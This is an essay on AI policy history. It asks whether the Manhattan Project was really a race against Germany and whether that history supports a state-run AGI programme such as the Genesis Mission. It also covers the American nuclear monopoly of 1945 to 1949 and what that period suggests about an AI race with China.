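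Germany could afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but spent the money on the V-2 rocket instead. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put the budget of Germany's uranium project at about 10 million marks. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks, which they estimate was as heavy a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project's 2 billion dollars was on the American one.

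The United States quickly pulled ahead of Germany in materials. In the middle of 1942 both countries had experimental reactors that multiplied neutrons but could not sustain a chain reaction. The German one, in Leipzig, held about 570 kilograms of uranium. By December Enrico Fermi had more than 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide in Chicago and had built the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. German factories made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal in the entire war, and no German reactor sustained a chain reaction.

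Historians still argue about how close the two projects were before then. Walker considers them comparable until the summer of 1942, after which the war increasingly disrupted German research. Reed (2025) disagrees in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book. By the end of 1941, British and American reports had covered how much uranium a bomb would need, how to trigger it and how powerful it would be, and Reed sees no German equivalent.

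Popp and colleagues go further and argue that the German bomb programme never started, so it could not have failed. Nobody in Germany had done what Frisch and Peierls did, they say, so the authorities had no proper basis for a decision. They think a German uranium bomb was out of the question. A few plutonium bombs were just possible by 1944, but only if an all-out effort had begun by about the middle of 1940, when Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for one. Walker replies that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means, since the scientists worked hard with what they had but the state never made the industrial effort. Both sides agree that the industrial effort did not exist, and for judging the race this matters more than their dispute.

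Some of the German scientists later gave a moral explanation for their failure. In August 1945, ten of the scientists were interned at an English country house fitted with hidden microphones when they heard about Hiroshima. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because they did not want to succeed, but Hahn said he did not believe that. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), which is sympathetic to Heisenberg, holds that he was happy to be spared the moral decision. Walker calls Heisenberg and his colleagues "neither heroes nor villains" and finds no sign that they slowed their research to deny Hitler a weapon.

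Heisenberg also made a modest race argument. In February 1942 he told German leaders that the Americans were probably working on fission, so Germany should continue its research. But he had already concluded that a bomb was probably beyond the enemy's means as well. The Nuclear Museum reports that when he heard the news of Hiroshima, he declared, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Advocates of speed can fairly point out that Germany's underestimate of the American effort was a more dangerous mistake than the Americans' overestimate of Germany, which was not racing to build a bomb. If the war in Europe had lasted until August 1945, Germany would have had no way to deter an atomic attack.

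### What the Allies knew

Evidence against a large German programme accumulated early, much of it in print. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. Popp and colleagues describe his findings and a similarly reassuring British report from August 1942. They doubt that the Americans ever studied the German journals systematically.

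Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says the British knew by the summer of 1942 that the Norwegian plant supplying heavy water for Germany's reactors was shipping it to only two addresses. It says they learned this from a source at the plant and did not tell the Americans. Small deliveries to laboratories fit an experimental project, but even a complete record of the shipments could not have ruled out a bomb, because heavy water is not used to separate uranium-235.

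The published papers had a similar weakness, because a government hiding a bomb project might let its physicists keep publishing harmless work. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that a new German paper whose authors seemed far behind might reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance". The paper was a secret report from January 1942 that the Germans had later released unchanged.

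*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, notes that the Americans made little effort to investigate Japan because they judged that it lacked the necessary uranium and industry and had too few physicists. They were more concerned about Germany, whose scientists they respected. In 1942 American scientists tried to gather intelligence through their own contacts but learned little of use. In the summer of 1943 the government therefore put General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, in charge of all atomic intelligence.

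He relied mainly on Alsos, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German research. The first evidence it found on the Continent, in 1944, was ambiguous. In Paris the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the team that the Germans were far from building a bomb, but Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's chief scientist, thought Joliot-Curie knew nothing about work inside Germany. In Belgium a mining company disclosed that it had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since 1940, as one would expect if Germany had a large programme.

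The answer came from Strasbourg, where the Germans had set up a university with several nuclear physicists. After the city fell in late November 1944, Alsos found gossipy, sometimes indiscreet letters between colleagues, from which a physicist could tell how little progress the Germans had made. Goudsmit later called the evidence irrefutable. Houghton more cautiously writes that it strongly indicated that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. It convinced the American leadership of this about eight months before the first test in New Mexico.

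### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he wanted a bomb that would deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admits he did not remember the exact words, but he was shocked. He had also begun to think the Germans were unlikely to be first, since the Americans were taking so long. He stayed for the time being because, according to his remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut.

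When Joseph Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He disproved the accusation, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who left because the German threat had gone.

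Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how their work was used.

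The leaders had their own reasons. The United States was still fighting Japan, and they had already spent most of what the bomb would cost. According to Wellerstein, the bomb began as a deterrent against a German one, but as the work advanced, officials came to assume that they would use it whether or not the enemy had one, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb. Towards the end, some scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of this change, but nobody in power took their proposals seriously. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, although it had never expected Japan to build one.

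### Was racing a mistake?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the atomic scientists were not really in a race, because Germany had no serious bomb programme for the Manhattan Project to deter. The project's main effect, he says, was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. He fears that AI researchers will likewise become convinced that they are racing a dangerous opponent, and will help to speed up a technology they consider unsafe.

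Christian Ruhl, who also studies such risks, replied that this argument relies partly on hindsight. He argued that people facing so much uncertainty should weigh the possible outcomes, and one of them was that a murderous dictatorship would get the bomb first and dominate its region or the world. He therefore thought the scientists and the government made the right choice. Belfield had already granted that they were arguably right at the time, but he stressed that accurate information would have been valuable in 1942 or 1943 and that it changed nothing when it did arrive.

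The two then wrote *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They say the scientists were "surely right" to press for a sprint in 1942 and that better intelligence could have reduced the need for it. This leaves little of the original disagreement about the decision to start.

When Roosevelt approved the larger effort in the autumn of 1941, Germany had not yet decided against building a bomb. Even a perfectly placed spy could have reported only that the German project was small, not that it would stay small. A year later, the same spy could have reported that Germany had decided against a bomb, and the Americans had not yet begun building their giant uranium and plutonium plants. The best time to check on the German project was therefore shortly after the decision to race, before most of the money was spent.

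### An illustrative calculation

A simple rule makes it easier to see what changed between 1941 and 1944. Racing pays if

**(chance the rival is building) × (cut in the chance it is first) × (harm if it is) > cost of racing.**

The second term is how much racing lowers the chance that a rival who is building the weapon will finish first. The cost includes the money, the people taken away from other work, and any harm from the weapon existing sooner. It excludes what is already spent, because stopping cannot recover it. The numbers below are invented, with the harm of Germany getting the bomb first set at 100.

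| Illustrative calculation | 1941 | End of 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Germany is building a bomb | 50% | 2% |
| Cut in the chance that it is first | 40 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Harm if it is first | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm avoided by racing | 20 | 0.1 |
| Cost of racing from then on | 5 | 2.5 |
| Does racing pay? | Yes | No |

In the 1941 case, the expected benefit of racing is four times the cost. Racing would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a German programme was above 12.5% (5/40). Someone could have thought a German bomb unlikely and still have supported the Manhattan Project, so Ruhl's defence of the original choice does not depend on the fear being accurate.

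By the end of 1944, the documents from Strasbourg had lowered the estimated chance that Germany had a bomb programme. Germany's approaching defeat had also reduced how much racing could lower the chance of Germany being first, because little time remained for a German bomb to appear. Continuing on these grounds would be justified only if the chance of a German programme were above 50%. The documents alone are enough to reject this justification, because even if racing still cut the chance of Germany being first by 40 points, the benefit would be only 0.8.

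The result for 1941 depends most on how much harm racing is assumed to do. Walker finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Japan. Someone who blames the project for the nuclear arms race might put the harm at 25 instead of 5, in which case racing is not worthwhile even in 1941. This is the strongest version of Belfield's case, but Soviet and American leaders might have built bombs a few years later anyway.

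The rule may also exaggerate the importance of being first. Rotblat wanted a deterrent, which can work even if a rival builds the weapon first, as long as the deterrent is ready soon afterward. The danger that justifies a race is that a rival will have the weapon alone for long enough to exploit it.

### Checking on rivals and stopping in time

With the same numbers, racing in 1941 without knowing whether Germany was building a bomb yields an expected net benefit of 15, which is the 20 in avoided harm minus the cost of 5. A government that could find out for certain first would race only if Germany was building one. It would have a 50% chance of gaining 35 and would otherwise spend and gain nothing, for an average of 17.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.5, or half the cost of the race.

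Imperfect information may be much less useful. Suppose a check never raises a false alarm but misses one real programme in five. If it finds nothing, the chance of a German programme falls from 50% to about 17%, which is still above the 12.5% needed to justify racing. This is a reasonable defence of Oppenheimer's caution about published papers, at least early in the war. By late 1944, when continuing required a chance above 50%, much weaker evidence would have been enough to stop. As a rival's opportunity shrinks, the people who want to continue should have to produce the evidence.

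In practice, nobody had the job of deciding whether to stop the project if Germany had no bomb. Groves ran both the bomb project and the effort to find out whether Germany had one. His intelligence officers did honest work and correctly concluded that it did not, but they reported to people who had no plan for acting on that conclusion. A useful stopping rule would have set out the project's purpose at the start, specified what evidence would end it, and given the decision to someone other than its director. The project might still have continued, because the war with Japan was a separate reason to build the bomb. But the government would have had to argue for that reason openly, at least among those who knew the secret, instead of letting it replace the original one unnoticed.

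Such rules would be harder to apply to AI. Chinese companies are clearly building advanced models, but it is uncertain whether the Chinese state is running the crash effort towards superintelligence that Aschenbrenner tells Americans to assume. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl pointed to the lead of the United States and its allies in chips, research and talent as a reason not to panic. But China could be racing from behind, and their assessment is now old. They also warned that software is harder to inspect than most weapons and that a country can fake progress in AI. Belfield suggests watching for signs such as top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, roughly as Peierls did with Germany.

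Other writers still treat the German race as a simple fact. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, says the reason for the Manhattan Project was to beat Germany. He compares today's AI researchers with the project's scientists, who in his account knew the dangers better than anyone but had no power to impose limits. The comparison is fair, but Rotblat's experience suggests that researchers who join a race because of a rival also need a way to learn that the rival has dropped out, and permission to tell their colleagues.

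Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety also depends on stopping at the right time. At the end of 1944, American leaders knew that Germany would not have a bomb in time, but they kept going at full speed. The comparison is imperfect because they were fighting a war, but leaders in an AI race would probably also find new reasons to continue.

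## The Manhattan Project as a model for a national AI programme

The Americans hurried to build the bomb because they believed they were racing Germany, but many people who now call for a new Manhattan Project care more about how they built it so quickly. In three years the project went from laboratory experiments to two working bomb designs, and its admirers infer that enough money under a single command could produce similarly fast progress in AI. This inference supports the premise that speed and concentration of effort decide who develops a technology first, and it could be sound even though Germany was not racing.

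### Calls for a second project

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to report on the security effects of trade with China. In 2024, the commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a new programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

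In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). He was visiting Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the first project enriched its uranium.

During the Manhattan Project, the US Army built and guarded the secret towns where the scientists worked. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen propose that it resume part of that role for AI. Reserve and National Guard units would help build data centres and power plants in short bursts. Teams of counterintelligence and cyber specialists would help companies keep spies out, while managing what rivals perceive so that tighter security doesn't speed up an arms race. Kwon and Jensen accept that AI research now depends more on a wide network of companies than on "secluded cloisters of scientists",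 so their plan mostly concerns the infrastructure and security around the research.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government's version of such a programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that winning the AI race required a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

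The work he ordered is quite different from what the Commission wanted, and does not include building AGI. The Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers will use it on at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The goal, according to the Department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is for the country's scientists and engineers to be twice as productive, and their work to have twice the impact, within ten years.

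The order gave the department 60 days to list the challenges, 120 days to plan how to bring in the data, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. It made the work subject to the money that Congress appropriates each year. The order itself committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*.

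*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the department offered $293 million to research teams in March 2026 and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July the department announced awards to 278 teams and demonstrated the platform, 240 days after the order. The demonstration came after several delays and was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (FedScoop, 2026). In October the department added $159 million for a second phase of projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

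By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux. The Department of Energy now uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of the order's "artificial intelligence", but the projects it describes are applications, such as speeding up the licensing of nuclear plants and simulating the electricity grid. Companies and other partners had pledged more than $800 million in support by July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and $2.5 billion by November. Much of this support is computing time and access to models.

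Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, but both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in fiscal 2027. The department is operating at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

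Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). According to AIP, critics had already complained that the administration was proposing to cut the department's Office of Science by 7%.

### How the wartime project worked

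General Leslie Groves had to deliver a specific product, a bomb that an aircraft could carry, in time to affect the war. Anyone could tell whether it worked. By 1942 physicists understood fission well enough to divide the job among engineers, who had to separate uranium-235 or make plutonium, shape the metal, and bring enough of it together quickly enough to explode.

In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos unexpectedly found that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simple gun-type design they had planned. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which uses precisely shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium.

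Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so the project paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge, engineers enriched uranium by using enormous magnets, by pumping uranium gas through fine barriers, and later by exploiting temperature differences in a liquid uranium compound. At Hanford, in Washington State, they built reactors to make plutonium. If each of four routes had an independent 50% chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%, but the government would have to pay for all four. All four ended up contributing. None of the uranium methods was fast enough alone, so the engineers ran them in sequence, each further enriching the output of the one before.

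Wartime powers let Groves take scarce supplies ahead of almost everyone else. In September 1942 he obtained authority to use the highest priority rating when he needed it. Copper was short, so the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for the coils of the Oak Ridge magnets.

The Army was the only customer, so nobody had to find a market for the bomb. Groves also limited most workers to the information their jobs required, so they did not know what they were making.

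The secrecy extended to Congress. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds, and officials turned away legislators who asked about it, including Senator Harry Truman, as Wellerstein recounts. Gil, who is in the opposite position, told Wilkinson, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress."

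### Costs then and now

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand. About 80% of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4% to Los Alamos. Wellerstein uses these figures to correct the view that the project was mainly scientific. They also show that the project was more like AI development than critics of the analogy usually allow, since AI companies are spending enormous sums on construction and equipment.

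AI companies are spending far more, relative to the economy, than the Manhattan Project did. The project took about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, according to Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, reproduces a projection by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, instead compares AI investment with the American railway boom of the 1870s, the last time private investors put 2–3% of GDP into a new kind of infrastructure.

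| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Private AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A usable atomic bomb | Double scientific productivity | Sell AI services and, for some companies, build AGI |
| Who pays | Federal government | Federal government and partners | Companies and their investors |
| Spending | About $2 billion in total | $467.8 million for fiscal 2027 (Senate draft) | $10.3 trillion for 2025–2032 (projected) |
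| Share of GDP | 0.4% at peak | Less than 0.01% | 3.6% a year on average |
| Timetable | About three years | Ten years | No fixed end |

These figures measure slightly different things, because companies build data centres to serve customers as well as to develop new models, and competing companies duplicate one another's work. Adjusting for these differences would still not make Genesis comparable in size to the Manhattan Project. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 0.02% of GDP.

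### When more money buys speed

How much a crash programme helps depends on what people know when it starts. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide up the problem. They describe such a problem as having a small "surface area", meaning that progress depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs, each building on the last. A problem with a large surface area has many well-defined parts that teams can work on at the same time. They say the field will be on the "runway" when the surface area of AGI is large enough for a Manhattan-sized effort to succeed within several years.

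A standard formula from parallel computing, Amdahl's law, makes the point more exact. Let *s* be the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and suppose extra resources make the rest go *n* times faster. Then:

**new time = old time × (s + (1 − s)/n)**

Suppose a project would take ten years, but the work that can be done in parallel is sped up tenfold. If half the work must happen in sequence, the project still takes 5.5 years. If only a tenth must, it takes 1.9 years. To finish in 3.5 years, the time Levin and Maas give for the Manhattan Project, no more than about 28% of the work can be sequential. In AI, the sequential part includes long training runs that must finish before researchers can learn from the results.

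In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a multibillion-dollar annual budget. Several technology companies could have funded one for a convincing plan. Levin and Maas also thought the private sector could not afford a sprint to AGI. Private investment has since far exceeded both thresholds, so by the same test many investors now believe AGI is within reach.

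They could be wrong, and some of the spending would make sense even if AGI never arrived. Levin and Maas also recall the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. They say the initiative aimed for what people would now call AGI, and they think it started much too early.

This is a problem for the Commission's recommendation. If a short, intensive effort can't produce AGI, a state programme would save little time. If it can, the companies are already making that effort, and more money brings smaller gains. With a quarter of the work sequential, raising *n* from 10 to 20 shortens the ten-year job only from 3.25 years to about 2.9. The better case for a state programme is that it could do things companies can't do separately, such as pooling their chips and researchers, or clearing land and power lines for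 a shared site.

Publicly announcing an American crash programme for AGI could make China less willing to cooperate. Levin and Maas expect states to lose interest in cooperation quite suddenly once they think a sprint would work, and the announcement might persuade China that a sprint would now succeed.

### Secrecy and release

People have called for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Wellerstein found that such phrases became common in American books only after the fall of the Soviet Union, and thinks most people who use them have forgotten what the original project was like. He believes only a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb would justify another.

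A programme to double scientific productivity does not meet that standard. A programme to beat China to superintelligence might, if Leopold Aschenbrenner is right about the stakes. Even then, Wellerstein's history of the Manhattan Project gives reasons for caution. The project's cost rose fivefold with very little outside scrutiny. Officials did not appoint a committee on postwar questions until May 1945, and the United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy. Secrecy kept Congress uninformed but did not keep out Soviet spies. A secret AGI project might likewise leave a few insiders to decide how much testing is enough, without reliably protecting the US lead.

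Gibbons asks who decides when to release the product to the public, a question Groves never faced. She compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, and thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But a president who launches a missile causes harm directly, whereas a company that releases a model may cause harm later, through people who use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. She wants the government to have time to deal with such threats.

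The wartime project is no guide here because its only customer was the Army. A state AGI programme could avoid the problem by keeping its models to itself, but would then give up much of their value. Kannegieter objects to treating AGI as a "wonder weapon" for this reason. He expects it to be a general-purpose technology, so success would take more than inventing it.

### Private money

The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the analogy because of who is paying for AI. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" fuel today's dangerous technologies. In a Financial Times column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), he calls the Manhattan Project a model of the state-run industrial policy that the Trump administration opposes. AI, by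 contrast, grew out of search engines and advertising. He adds that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential danger, people immediately suspect them of wanting regulation to protect their market position. A South China Morning Post commentary makes a similar point about Genesis, describing Washington's move from owner to "mere tenant".

The contrast is somewhat overstated. Private companies such as DuPont and Chrysler worked on the bomb, and Tooze himself notes that nuclear contractors later worked hard to keep Washington on alert and the money flowing. Private finance can also direct resources on a large scale. Mason's *Green Energy, AI, and Planning* calls finance a form of planning because funding gives a business the authority to take the labour and materials it needs, up to a limit. Groves's priority rating gave him much the same authority, although investors now choose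 the purpose.

Tooze is more persuasive about stopping. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping the AI build-out might cause one, and the risk extends well beyond the technology companies' shareholders. According to New Left Review, bondholders are supplying most of the money for Meta's planned $30 billion data centre in Louisiana. Tooze's *AI in the bond market* cites a forecast that by 2030 five of the ten biggest borrowers in the American investment-grade corporate bond market will be large data-centre builders.

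American leaders continued the bomb project after the original reason for it had disappeared, even though stopping would have cost investors almost nothing. Leaders who wanted to pause AI for six months of safety work, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would face similar momentum and a possible financial crisis. Supporters of a state programme could use this to argue for public funding, since a government laboratory could pause without defaulting on its bonds and could continue if investors lost confidence.

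### Ambition and coordination

Defenders of the comparison can reply that most of these differences are irrelevant because, in making it, the administration was not claiming that AI resembles fission. Trump's order compares urgency and ambition. Wright described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as times when the country's "brightest minds and industries have answered the call". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called Genesis the largest mobilisation of federal science since Apollo, according to McKenzie.

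This is a reasonable defence of Genesis as a coordination effort. Giving 17 national laboratories and dozens of companies a single way to log in is dull but useful work, and Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that it was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. But it would be worth doing even if China had no AI industry. If the speakers are comparing only the ambition of the two projects, they are using the Manhattan Project as a rallying cry, and the Manhattan Project's success is no evidence that Genesis will succeed.

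Genesis also lacks a goal as clear as building a bomb. China-US Focus contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, which plainly aimed to change the course of the war. No test can show that American science has become twice as productive the way the test in the New Mexico desert showed that the bomb worked. IFP, a think tank that broadly supports Genesis, wants Congress to insist on concrete goals before backing it.

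The Commission cannot defend the analogy as being only about ambition, because it recommended a programme to race to acquire AGI. The analogy supports that recommendation only if the Manhattan Project's wartime methods would also work for an AGI programme.

In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that the project has lessons for AI but that China has learned them better. They attribute the bomb more to decades of open science, government support for basic research and openness to foreign talent than to a three-year rush to build it. They say China is now applying these lessons to AI by funding it steadily and cultivating talent.

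The history supports the argument about talent, since Fermi, like Szilard, Frisch and Peierls, was a refugee from fascism. It gives less support to the argument about government money, because universities and private foundations paid for most basic research before the war, and Washington paid for little. Vannevar Bush's report urging the government to take over this funding, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, appeared in July 1945, the month of the first atomic test.

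Germany also had excellent physicists and a long scientific tradition, but it never built the factories. The American scientific base made a bomb possible, but the United States built one quickly because of its crash programme. If Burnham and Fixler are right about China, the United States needs to fund research steadily and welcome foreign scientists, and both take years to produce results.

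## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

After the Manhattan Project succeeded in 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. This monopoly is the closest historical match to what people on both sides of the AI debate imagine, in which one country has a revolutionary weapon and its main rival does not.

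Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that superintelligence will bring back a situation unseen since the early nuclear age, in which "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also claims that American leadership limited the spread of nuclear weapons through a bargain, backed by American military power, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and they accepted rules against building bombs. If the first claim is right, the United States should have been able to impose its will on the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949.

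### A small arsenal

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States had very few atomic bombs left. The Department of Energy (1993) and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* give different yearly totals.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Part of the gap between the two counts may come from whether unassembled bombs are included. When the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman in April 1947, the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. On either count, most of the growth came in the last two years, after tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs that got more power from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb entered production only in March 1949. The stockpile later peaked at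 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

Delivering the bombs was also difficult. In 1948 only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry them, and these planes needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industry by 30–40%. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

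Hardly anyone knew how small the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that governed American atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Congress was voting on military budgets without knowing whether the country had enough of its main weapon to be useful.

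### Stalin's response

David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Stalin wanted his own bomb as soon as possible. Until he had it, he wanted to deny the United States any diplomatic benefit from its bomb, which meant never looking frightened. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and in private he accused his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, of being too soft on the West. He could take this stance because he did not expect an American attack. The United States was demobilising, and he thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away.

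During the monopoly, Communist parties backed by Moscow took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. American and British transport planes supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Holloway regards the blockade as a deliberate show of nerve that backfired, because it helped bring about NATO.

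The bomb may still have restrained Stalin. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes supplying Berlin, and the Soviet army did not march west. But Stalin may never have intended to invade, so it is hard to credit the monopoly with stopping him. Michael Gordin, a historian of science at Princeton, told the Carnegie Council (2010) that an invasion was never very likely, judging by the documents. His evidence of restraint in Korea is stronger. After the Soviet test, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung again asked Stalin for permission to attack the South, and Stalin agreed, even though the test had used up his only bomb. Gordin thinks the test was a major motive for the attack, but he warns that the North Korean archives remain closed. If he is right, the monopoly had discouraged some Soviet adventures, but it gave the United States much less than dominance.

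### An offer from the leader

Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is plainly winning has a precedent in the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and objected to inspections, and the talks deadlocked.

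Holloway found that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the American and Soviet governments discussed how to schedule negotiations but never what the bomb meant for the two countries. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb to pressure Moscow. When Holloway began his research, he shared the physicist Niels Bohr's view that telling Stalin about the bomb early could have led to cooperation. He no longer does, because he thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, although some candour might have made relations less hostile.

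Stalin could refuse the Baruch Plan because he expected to catch up. Aschenbrenner's deal assumes a rival that knows it cannot catch up, so the plan's failure does not rule the deal out. But the United States would have to convince Chinese leaders that they could not catch up, and its nuclear monopoly did not convince Stalin of that.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known as a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell usually argued that the West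 should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control, and carry out the threat only if Moscow refused.

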